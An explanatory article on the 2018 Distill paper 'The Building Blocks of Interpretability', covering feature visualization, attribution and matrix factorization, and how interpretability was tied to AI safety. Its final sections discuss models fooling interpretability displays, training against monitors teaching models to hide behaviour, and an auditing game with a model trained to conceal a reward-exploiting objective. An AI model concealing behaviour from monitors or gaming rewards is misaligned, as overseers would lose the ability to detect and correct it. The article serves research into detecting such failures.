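# "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" and the safety case for interpretability research in 2018

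## How researchers made pictures of what neurons detect, 2015 to 2017

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is an article about how to look inside neural networks that classify images. Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five colleagues, most of them at Google's AI research group Google Brain, published it in the online journal *Distill* in March 2018. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what a neural network computes and why it gives its outputs. The article combined two existing kinds of tool: pictures of what the parts of a network respond to, and estimates of how much each part affects the result. Olah and his colleagues hoped these tools would help people oversee AI systems and make them safe. Olah and others at Google had been working on the pictures since 2015.

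### An image classifier from the inside

Most of this work uses one network, GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Programs in the competition sort photographs into 1,000 classes, some of them as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. The team's entry averaged the predictions of seven versions of the network. It won, with the correct class missing from its top five predictions for 6.67 percent of the images.

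GoogLeNet takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a grid of numbers, which pass through 22 layers of fairly simple arithmetic. A neuron in one of these layers adds up numbers from the layer before, each multiplied by a weight, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to a given input. A training program sets the weights by going through about 1.2 million labelled photographs and adjusting the weights little by little until the right classes tend to get the highest scores.

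Networks of this type apply each detector, with the same weights, at every position in the image. Each detector is called a channel. The activations of a layer therefore form a block, with two dimensions for position and a third for the channel. The layer mixed4d has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, so a single photograph produces 103,488 activations in that layer.

The last layer outputs 1,000 raw scores called logits, one per class. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. This matters for the pictures because a class's probability can rise even when the evidence for that class stays the same. For example, if there are only two classes and both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 50 percent. If one logit then falls to −1, the other class's probability rises to 95 percent.

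Training depends on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when another number in the network changes slightly. During training, that number is a weight. Researchers can also hold the weights fixed and calculate the gradient for each pixel, which shows whether making that pixel brighter or darker would raise a chosen output.

### From DeepDream to single neurons

The idea of using gradients to draw what a network responds to is older than GoogLeNet. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman credited it to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, and applied it to a classifier trained on ImageNet. They produced ghostly but recognizable pictures by starting with a blank image and changing it to maximize the logit of one class minus a penalty on the size of the pixel values.

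The technique became famous in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever activations the layer already had. A cloud that looked faintly like a bird became more birdlike, which strengthened the same activations at the next step, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream* (2015), and a small art movement grew up around it.

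The post also showed a practical use for generated images, which can reveal errors that accuracy scores do not. Images generated for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The network had learned the arm as part of the object, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it.

DeepDream, however, amplifies a whole layer at once, so its pictures blend everything in that layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) visualized the parts individually. Their article, *Feature Visualization*, published in *Distill* that November, came with a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet. A short Google Research post announcing it, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), summarizes the progression through the layers as edges, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally objects.

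### How to make the picture

Feature visualization means making an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, channel or combination of neurons. The program starts with an image of random noise. It feeds the image through the network, computes a number called the objective, finds the gradient of that number with respect to every pixel, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the number. It then repeats these steps with the changed image. This is gradient ascent, the reverse of training, which takes small steps to reduce an error.

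The objective determines what the picture shows. To study one neuron, the researcher uses the activation of one channel at one position. To study a whole channel, the researcher uses its activations at all positions together, so the pattern can appear anywhere and usually fills the frame. Most of the images in the article are of this kind. To draw a class, the researcher uses its logit, because using its probability gave worse pictures. Simonyan and colleagues had already attributed this to the effect in the two-class example above: the program can raise the probability by suppressing the other classes instead of drawing the intended one. *Feature Visualization* mentions another possible cause, that softmax makes the optimization harder, and does not decide between the two.

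The method fails when run as described. The image fills with high-frequency patterns, meaning abrupt changes from one pixel to the next, which look like nonsense to a person but produce very high activations. "Feature Visualization" (2017) connects these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong class. The cause was not fully understood, but layers that shrink the grid seem to be part of it. Max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the gradient travelling back towards the pixels reaches only that value's position. Several such layers in a row create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which builds up in the image over thousands of steps.

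So some constraint has to keep the image closer to something a camera might produce. Researchers had tried three families of them.

*Frequency penalties* reduce the noise directly. The objective penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or the program blurs the image slightly after each step. Real edges are also high-frequency, so these methods weaken them along with the noise. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges helps somewhat.

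*Random transformations* shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. A pattern that activates the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place no longer activates it reliably, while an ear can move by three pixels and still activate a neuron that detects ears. Even small movements help a lot, especially when combined with a general penalty on high frequencies. The method assumes that the neuron still responds to its feature after such movements, so it would work less well for a neuron tuned to one precise angle.

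*Learned priors* use a separate model, trained on photographs, to keep the search among images that the model can generate or scores as likely. The resulting pictures are by far the most realistic, but they are also the hardest to trust, because a convincing dog's nose may come from the separate model rather than the network under study.

A stronger constraint makes the picture look more natural, but makes it less certain that the neuron is responsible for what appears in it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used fairly weak constraints. They relied on random transformations and on changing how the program represents the image, which they regarded as a different kind of remedy.

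With this change, the program adjusts the strengths of rescaled waves instead of the values of pixels. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, called its Fourier representation. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and most of the variation is broad and gradual. The strengths of the waves, however, are uncorrelated as long as the relation between neighbouring pixels is the same all over the image. The method rescales the waves so that every frequency carries equal energy in typical images, and removes the correlations between red, green and blue in a similar way.

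Let the image be x = Mu, where u holds the wave strengths and M converts them into pixels. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, a plain gradient step of size η on u changes the image by ηMMᵀg, whereas a step on the pixels would change it by ηg. M magnifies the low frequencies and shrinks the high ones, so broad shapes form quickly and fine grain slowly. The best possible image is the same as before, but the search takes a different route and may stop at a different image, because a problem like this has many local peaks. The authors could not tell whether they had only sped up the search or had also constrained it. The image kept improving as they added steps, which suggests they had only sped it up, but the noise still seemed to diminish with every other constraint switched off, which suggests they had also constrained it.

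The published settings specify 2,560 steps per image with Adam, a standard gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels and shifted it by up to 16 pixels. It then scaled the image by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

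### Why not just look at photographs?

A much easier way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the training photographs through the network and pick those that activate it most. "Feature Visualization" (2017) argues that photographs mix causes with things that merely accompany them. If the top photographs for a neuron all show towers against a blue sky, the neuron may respond to towers or to sky, and more photographs like these won't show which. To make an optimized image, a program starts from noise and adds only what raises the neuron's activation.

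Photographs offer more variety than optimized images. They show what activates a neuron weakly as well as strongly, whereas optimization tends to produce one extreme case. To get several different images, "Feature Visualization" (2017) describes optimizing a batch together and adding a diversity term to the objective. For each image, the program multiplies the activations of every pair of channels at each position in a layer, then sums the products over all positions. The resulting table, a Gram matrix borrowed from work on imitating artistic styles, records which features occur together but not where. The diversity term penalizes similarity between the tables of different images, so moving the same dog to another corner does not reduce the penalty.

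Unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows how diverse images can correct a misreading. The ordinary optimized image has two eyes and edges that curve downwards, which suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. But some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards. All of them have the texture of fur. A second look at the photographs broadly supported this reading, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble a dog's coat. The first image did activate the unit strongly, but it was only one case out of many and invited the wrong generalization.

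The diversity term also has faults. Pushing the images to differ can add things unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, and it does not separate cases the way a person would. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to balls, it produced several kinds of ball but did not cleanly distinguish soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), the diverse images optimized to activate unit 55 in layer mixed4e show cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers now call a unit that responds to several unrelated things a polysemantic neuron. The article doesn't name this behavior, but the term "poly-semantic" appears four months later in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already found neurons whose optimized image was a hybrid, in one case of a yellow dog and a bathtub, in *Multifaceted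 Feature Visualization* (2016).

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, from the harmless case of a neuron that responds to a dog's head from both the left and the right. It also argues that unit 55 does not detect some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because the images for it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Cammarata has since changed his mind, and argues in a 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread such examples. Polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

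This led "Feature Visualization" (2017) to question whether the neuron is the right thing to study. The alternative is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. If a layer's activations are coordinates in a space with one axis per neuron, a single neuron is the direction along one axis, and there are infinitely many other directions. Some combinations behave sensibly. For example, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Earlier research disagreed about whether the axes themselves are special.

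In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found nothing special about individual neurons. From images that the network had not trained on, they picked those that most activated a single neuron, then those with the highest value along a random direction. In both networks they tested, one that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the images for a random direction seemed to belong together just as well as the images for a neuron. But they judged this by eye, and people are good at finding a theme in a row of pictures.

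In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection of neurons with a count of the concepts they detect. They assembled photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and for each neuron selected the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. They counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if the overlap between those regions and the labelled ones exceeded 4 percent of their combined area, a lenient threshold. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. The rotation can be undone before the next layer without changing the network's outputs, so the drop cannot come from damage to the network.

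This is the better evidence of the two, though the method can recognize only concepts on its list. *Feature Visualization* reports, from its authors' experience, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. That is compatible with both results, since a random direction can have a plausible set of top images without closely matching any one concept. The random rotation shows only that neurons are more interpretable than directions chosen at random, and a better way of choosing directions might give a different result. In *Feature Visualization*, the researchers admitted to having "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist. Using GoogLeNet may also have made neurons look more interpretable than they are in other networks, because its neurons appear to be unusually easy to interpret. Olah's group was still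 investigating why in 2018.

### What the pictures left out

*Feature Visualization* mentions a second line of research, attribution, but does not explore it. Attribution means estimating how much each part of an input or hidden layer contributed to an output. A saliency map shows attribution as a heatmap over an image. In Simonyan and colleagues' version, a pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the class score a lot.

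A saliency map can mark the side of a dog's head as important without showing whether the ear, the fur or the outline mattered. A feature visualization can show that a channel responds to floppy ears, but not whether that channel affected the network's classification of a particular photograph as "Labrador retriever". In the Google research blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that the previous year's work had been "missing something important", namely how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

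## "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" and related methods of 2018

Olah and Satyanarayan followed individual photographs through GoogLeNet to connect neurons to the network's answers. For their main example, a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, they compared the classes "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" to find out which detectors and which parts of the photograph supported each.

### A dictionary of pictures

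"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" treats a layer's activations as a cube, with one neuron per cell, that can be sliced in different ways. In the layer mixed4d, the column at one position holds 528 activations, which together record everything the layer detects there. The slice for one channel holds 196 activations and records where that channel responds.

Olah and Satyanarayan wrote on Google's blog that being told "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is of little help even to experts. In a semantic dictionary, they sort the channels by activation and replace each channel's index number with its feature visualization. The entry for the puppy's ear then includes pictures of floppy ears.

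"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" does not label GoogLeNet's features with words. The network has several floppy ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and what surrounds it, and the label "floppy ear" would erase those differences. Other features look familiar but have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, and a network may also learn features that resemble nothing people have a word for.

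A semantic dictionary covers one position at a time. To show the whole photograph, the researchers made a picture for each position, optimized for all 528 of its activations together, and arranged the 196 pictures in a grid. Grids for early layers show edges, and grids for later ones show ears, snouts and legs. Separate optimizations come out differently even when the activations are similar, so one snout may face left and the next one right. Code in the notebook *Activation Grids* reduces this problem by building each picture from its own parameters plus a blend of six shared sets, weighted so that positions with similar activations share more. The optimization can still produce any picture, but it finds matching ones more easily.

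Four months later, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) explored this kind of trick more generally in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*. A feature visualization program can adjust anything that produces an image, not just pixels or waves, as long as gradients can pass back through the process. By sharing parameters between frames, they made series of pictures that change gradually from one neuron's feature to another's while the eyes stay in the same place. Pictures made for a single neuron do not show which areas of the image the neuron depends on. To show this, they gave every pixel an opacity, placed the image on a new random background at each step, and multiplied the objective by one minus the average opacity. An area stays opaque only if it raises the activation enough to outweigh the penalty, so the unimportant parts fade away. Much of the rest of the article concerns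 art, including textures for three-dimensional models.

### Estimating what each neuron contributes

To estimate how much a detector's response affected the result, the researchers used a simple form of attribution. If h is a neuron's activation and z is the logit of a class, the neuron's estimated contribution to the logit is

h × ∂z/∂h,

the activation times the gradient. The formula assumes that the gradient would stay the same if the activation fell all the way to zero.

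Suppose a "floppy ear" channel has an activation of 4 at some position, and the gradient of the Labrador logit is 0.5. The neuron contributes 4 × 0.5 = +2 to "Labrador retriever". If the gradient of the tiger cat logit is −0.25, the same neuron contributes −1 to "tiger cat". A neuron that responds to grass might have an activation of 10 and a gradient of zero for both classes, so it would come first in the dictionary but contribute nothing to either class.

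These contributions can be added up in two ways. Adding up all 528 channels at one position gives spatial attribution, a saliency map drawn over a hidden layer. Olah and Satyanarayan objected that ordinary saliency maps show only one class at a time and score individual pixels, which mean little apart from their neighbours and change with the photograph's brightness. In a hidden layer, one can ask whether the floppy ear at a position mattered, which is closer to what people want to know. The researchers calculated each position's contribution to all 1,000 classes and compressed the results into a single overlay. Pointing at a position shows the classes it supports most.

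"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" altered the gradient for its spatial attribution maps, because max pooling would have filled them with noise and checkerboard patterns. At each max pooling layer, it shared the gradient among all the inputs in proportion to their activations, and it cancelled the remaining checkerboard patterns. This makes the maps easier to read, but they no longer follow the network's true gradient.

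The other way, channel attribution, adds up each channel's contributions over all 196 positions and ranks the channels by how much they raised or lowered a class's score. The interface shows the picture for each top channel, with a heatmap of where the channel responded in the photograph. For the puppy and kitten, a reader can see which channels raised the score for "Labrador retriever" and which raised it for "tiger cat".

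The same formula works between hidden layers, with a later neuron's activation in place of the logit. Clicking on a channel shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later ones it supported most. A user can trace a class back to a floppy ear detector, and then to the earlier channels that feed it.

Both totals lose information. Spatial attribution does not show which detector at the ear was responsible. Channel attribution can hide a large effect. For example, a channel that adds 3 to a logit at one position and subtracts 3 at another has a total of zero. Looking at every neuron separately would avoid this, but mixed4d has 103,488 of them. There are fewer channels, but the researchers estimated that checking every one with a slight effect would still take hours.

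### Grouping the neurons

Many neurons in a layer respond together, so a few well-chosen groups can stand for most of them. The researchers found the groups with non-negative matrix factorization. They first flatten the cube into a table A with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. The algorithm then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ WH.

With six groups, W has 196 rows and 6 columns, and H has 6 rows and 528 columns. Each row of H is a mixture of channels, which feature visualization can turn into a single picture, and the matching column of W maps where that mixture occurs. The algorithm minimizes the squared difference between A and WH while allowing no negative entries in W or H, so one group cannot cancel another. In the researchers' experience, groups found with this restriction seem more independent and more meaningful than groups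 found without it, although they reproduce the activations less efficiently.

The reader now has six groups to look at instead of 103,488 activations. The two small tables together hold 4,344 numbers, about 4 percent of the original. Attribution also works for a group, by adding up the contributions of its activations. When the researchers split mixed4d into six groups for the puppy and kitten, two of the groups each added about 3.75 to the "Labrador retriever" logit and slightly lowered the "tiger cat" logit. Another group raised "tiger cat" by 1.2 and lowered "Labrador retriever" by 0.5.

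This compression loses information because every position has to be a blend of the same six groups. A channel with a weak activation and a large gradient may be lost, since the algorithm is fitted to the activations without regard to their effect on the output. Olah and Satyanarayan point out that one could instead factorize the attributions to show what caused the current result, or the gradients to show what would change it. The groups are also specific to one photograph and have to be recomputed for the next. The researchers split each activation according to its attribution to the later groups before factorizing, so that the groups in one layer would build on those in another. They expected someone to find a better way of linking the layers.

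*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) measured how important a concept chosen by a person is to a whole class of images. Its method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2018. To study stripes, for example, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the stripes. For each zebra photograph, the program calculates the directional derivative ∇z · v, which is the rate at which the zebra logit z rises as the activations move slightly along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. It measures how consistently stripes favour "zebra",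 but not by how much. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. With only 30 pictures per concept, they found that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This fits the images that Google researchers had generated in 2015, in which dumbbells had arms attached.

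### A grammar for interfaces, and Lucid

Olah and Satyanarayan also proposed a systematic way to describe such displays, which they call a grammar. Each element of an interface has a content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, such as feature visualization or an ordinary chart. Each also has a substrate, which is a layer and how it is divided into neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations such as filtering connect the elements. For example, the comparison of "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" shows the channels of mixed4d as feature visualizations, filters them by attribution to the two classes, and adds a heatmap when the reader points at one.

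The grammar is mainly useful for finding combinations that nobody has tried. For example, Koh and Liang had developed a way to estimate how much each training photograph influenced a prediction. If training photographs were added as a substrate, an interface could show which of them caused the floppy ear detectors to respond, or caused those detectors to raise the Labrador logit. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" suggests this interface but does not implement it.

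The code for "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" came out on the same day as the article. It included Lucid, a neural network visualization library written mainly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and notebooks that run in a web browser and reproduce the article's pictures without any setup. This made it easy to try the methods on other networks. Lucid is no longer under development; the open-source software index ecosyste.ms lists it as archived, with the last change in February 2023.

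### How far to trust the pictures and the numbers

The researchers described their interfaces as speculative and discussed two doubts about them in a section of the article. One was whether a neuron means roughly the same thing in every image and whether its feature visualization shows that meaning accurately, as every semantic dictionary assumes. Olah and Satyanarayan relied on the checks in *Feature Visualization*, such as the diverse images. Many neurons in GoogLeNet passed these checks, but many others, including the polysemantic ones, had no clear meaning. For those, they suggested showing several pictures per neuron or replacing the neurons with directions that are easier to tell apart. They added that a detector can be useful to think about even if it sometimes misfires.

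That is reasonable for a person exploring a network, but someone who relies on the dictionary cannot spot a misfire from a single picture per channel. GoogLeNet's neurons are also unusually interpretable, so choosing that network favours the method.

They also doubted whether attribution makes sense at all, since an output may depend on how several neurons interact. Suppose a logit equals h₁ × h₂, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3. The gradient with respect to h₁ is 3, so the formula credits the first neuron with 2 × 3 = 6. It also credits the second with 3 × 2 = 6. The two credits add up to 12, although the logit is only 6.

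One could instead start with both neurons at zero and switch them on one after the other. If h₁ comes on first, the product stays at zero until h₂ comes on and raises it to 6, so h₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, h₁ gets all of it. The researchers call this path-dependence. The credit depends on the path from "off" to "on", and nothing in the network determines which path is right.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had studied this problem for inputs. Yan later reviewed the Distill article. Their method, integrated gradients, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to their actual values, and adds up the effect of each along the way. In the example, each neuron receives 3, and the credits add up to 6. The method also corrects another fault of plain gradients. If an output rises from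 0 to 1 and then levels off, the gradient on the flat part is zero, so an input that caused the whole rise receives no credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line, which integrated gradients follows, is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But averaging over all the orders in which inputs can be switched on also does this, and it can give different answers. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two inputs, a = 1 and b = 3, and both start at zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, while averaging gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective". GoogLeNet could contain such a case, because it consists largely of weighted sums and rectifiers, which can compute the smaller of a and b as a − max(0, a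 − b).

Olah and Satyanarayan suggested that interfaces could show how path-dependent an attribution is. They also argued that path dependence is not a problem between adjacent layers, because the relation between them is "essentially linear". In a weighted sum, each term is exactly the contribution of one neuron, whatever the order. This holds for a single layer of weights, but the named layers of GoogLeNet are blocks that contain more than one. In the design that Szegedy and colleagues published, two layers of weights with a rectifier between them separate mixed4c from 352 of the 528 channels in mixed4d.

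For layers further apart, the researchers relied only on their experience. They had found attribution between high-level features and the output much more consistent than attribution to the pixels, and believed path-dependence was not the dominant problem. They may well have been right, but the article contains no measurements to show this.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also states that the exact attribution method did not matter for its purposes, because a better one could replace it. That is true of the design of an interface, but less true of the conclusions people draw from it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a method's results are meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks,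 in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey covers attribution to inputs, so attribution to hidden layers may work better.

The article reports no user study or benchmark, even though Olah and his colleagues thought that a trustworthy interface is one that does not mislead its users. Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps mislead people. They trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them, then removed the captions to find out whether each network relied on the caption or the rest of the image. They showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how much each of the two mattered. The participants' answers were right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Olah and his colleagues wanted to improve on such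 pixel maps, but they did not run a similar test on semantic dictionaries or channel attribution.

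## How Google Brain and OpenAI researchers linked interpretability to safety

Olah and Satyanarayan opened their article with three reasons for explaining a neural network's decisions: to build confidence in how it will behave in the real world, to detect bias, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. In their more ambitious conclusion, they wrote that if researchers can build powerful interfaces that people can trust, interpretability could support "meaningful human oversight" and help create "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". An aligned system does what people intend.

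Olah had already worked on AI safety, having co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on how machine learning systems could cause accidents. In its acknowledgments, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" credits six people for conversations about interpretability and safety. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, co-wrote the 2016 paper with Olah. The others are Tom Brown, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson.

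### Two companies, two descriptions

Olah and Satyanarayan announced the work on Google's research blog without mentioning safety. They presented it as an answer to the question of how neural networks do what they do, and compared it to an MRI scan. Six days later, in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, Olah (2018) told a wider audience that nobody knew exactly how a network decides whether a dog is a retriever or a beagle. Neither post mentions bias or human oversight.

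Olah signed the second post, on March 12, 2018, as a Google research scientist. Within a year he had moved to OpenAI. On March 6, 2019, the two companies announced a joint project, activation atlases, which map what a neural network layer detects across a million images. Writing for Google in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter (2019) described a "machine-learned alphabet for images" and hoped the atlases would make machine learning more accessible.

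Olah and Ludwig Schubert wrote OpenAI's announcement, which begins with auditing. Engineers can review every path through critical ordinary software, or even prove that it works, but they can do far less of this with a neural network. Olah and Schubert argued that this makes networks harder to audit and, where the stakes are high, harder to make safe. They called the collaboration "safety-relevant research". Both announcements describe mistakes that the atlases revealed, but only OpenAI's relates them to safety and fairness.

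This was probably only because the companies were addressing different readers. The research was the same, and Olah had written about safety in *Distill* while he was still at Google.

### Christiano's argument for looking inside

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) does not explain in any detail how interpretability would make AI safe. Christiano, then at OpenAI, had published a more detailed argument a month earlier. He began by observing that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because a single rare failure could do irreversible damage. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful rather than merely making a mistake.

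Christiano discussed three remedies. In adversarial training, a second program searches for inputs that make the system fail, and developers train the system on those inputs. The search can always miss some. In verification, developers prove mathematically that no input leads to bad behavior, but this requires a precise definition of bad behavior, which nobody knows how to write. The third remedy was transparency, his word for interpretability. His examples were *Feature Visualization* and the earlier work of Simonyan and colleagues.

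He illustrated the benefit with a thought experiment about aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. If the aliens only test behavior, they will see people who faithfully solve every problem they are given, especially after a few generations of removing everyone who refuses. If the aliens could read people's thoughts, they might discover that people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

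The argument that such thoughts should be visible starts from the premise that a malign failure takes intelligence. Training makes a part of a network intelligent only by improving what that part does on the training data, so a part that is almost never active on those data cannot become intelligent. Whatever would drive a malign failure must therefore already be active during training, even if it causes no harm there. Researchers could then look for it by watching the network process its training data, without having to consider every possible input.

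Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised two objections. He thought transparency would add some safety but doubted that it could offer a guarantee, since nobody can be sure that the tools will show every possible failure in a form people understand. He also thought the argument assumed that AI systems would not generalize well beyond their training data. Christiano denied this, saying that a network can behave intelligently in new situations, but that the parts it uses there must have become intelligent by doing something useful in training. Shah accepted this answer.

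His doubt about guarantees still stands. Christiano's argument narrows down where to look, but a researcher could have the right activations on screen and not recognize what they mean. Christiano thought understanding a model's thoughts probably requires being much smarter than the model. He hoped to get around this with amplification, in which people use AI assistants to oversee a model they could not oversee alone.

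### Olah's four uses for interpretability

The fullest account of Olah's reasoning is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a person. Olah commented that the account was "pretty accurate", but credited many of the ideas to a wider group of people around *Distill*. He listed four uses for interpretability, starting with the one he considered most important.

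*Auditing* means examining a model before release. If developers find that it has learned something dangerous, they can throw it away and train another. Hubinger added that this works only if the model is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

*Deliberate design* would replace much of the trial and error in machine learning with an understanding of why a model works. Olah also hoped it would change what researchers consider normal. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer calculate the loads, they will notice when the calculation is missing.

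The same understanding could also help people build more powerful AI sooner. Olah accepted this risk and thought the benefits would outweigh it. He also pointed out that trial and error was hard to beat. His team had found a cluster of neurons in GoogLeNet that detect three-dimensional curvature, and concluded that adding neurons there might help the network handle curved shapes. Meanwhile, other researchers had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

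*Feedback on process* means using interpretability during training so that a model learns from judgments of both its answers and how it reached them.

*Microscope AI*, a term coined by Nick Cammarata, is the most unusual of the four. Developers would train a model to predict data, then study its internals to find out what it had learned about the world. People would act on that knowledge, and the model would never act itself. With Google Translate, for instance, this approach would give linguists access to everything the program had learned about language, not just its translations. Olah agreed that systems that act for themselves would probably be more competitive, and he put less weight on this idea than on the others.

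All four uses depend on people being able to understand large networks. Olah thought this was possible, partly because better image classifiers seemed to him to have clearer concepts. He imagined working through every neuron to translate a network into readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post after Olah's group had published its first work on circuits in 2020, was not convinced. He argued that a system may use simple concepts that are still hard to find. People easily understand human concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain. The circuits work had required researchers to inspect weights and neurons by hand, which Filan did not expect to scale. He also considered Go a natural test for microscope AI. Players had learned a great deal from the moves of superhuman Go programs, but as far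 as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game by looking inside one.

Olah had partly anticipated such doubts in the 2019 discussion. Critics often told him that his methods would fail on language models or much larger models, and he thought this was a reasonable concern. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought image networks were impossible to understand, and he worried that critics would keep changing their criteria.

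### Training a model on what the interface shows

In the 2018 article, Olah and Satyanarayan proposed feedback on process, in which people judge how a model makes decisions as well as what it produces. This extends training from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and the training program adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. People can only judge what they notice. Discrimination may be spread over thousands of decisions, none of which looks wrong by itself. A model may also make decisions in a way that causes harm only in situations that never arise in training. If people could see how the model decides, they could train it to make the right decisions "for the right reasons".

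This is possible because nearly all the article's methods are differentiable, so a training program can calculate how to change the weights to change what the interface shows. But training can change the display without fixing the model. Suppose a model that screens job applicants relies on signs of their sex, and reviewers penalize it whenever a neuron for this lights up in the interface. The penalty falls if the model stops using the information, but also if it spreads the information over several neurons whose pictures look harmless, and nothing in the penalty favors the first outcome. Olah and Satyanarayan warned that such training could "lead to the model fooling us", and that it requires much more trustworthy tools than ordinary exploration does.

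Christiano had similarly argued that if developers repeatedly repaired the failures that transparency revealed, they might remove exactly the failures they could understand and keep the ones they could not. He advised anyone with doubts about their methods to treat a failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rethink the project. Hubinger saw the same risk, but thought that feedback could also steer training away from models that nobody can interpret, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that training against a monitor can remove unwanted behavior, but can also teach a model to hide it.

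### From the auditing game to monitoring

Auditing puts less pressure on the tools because developers do not train the model on the results. But developers who discard models until one passes will still tend to end up with a model whose faults the tools miss.

Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to work out what had changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger did not report how often the auditors succeeded, which Filan asked about in his review.

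In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played a version of the game with a language model. They gave the model a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one model, and no one who has learned the objective can repeat the game.

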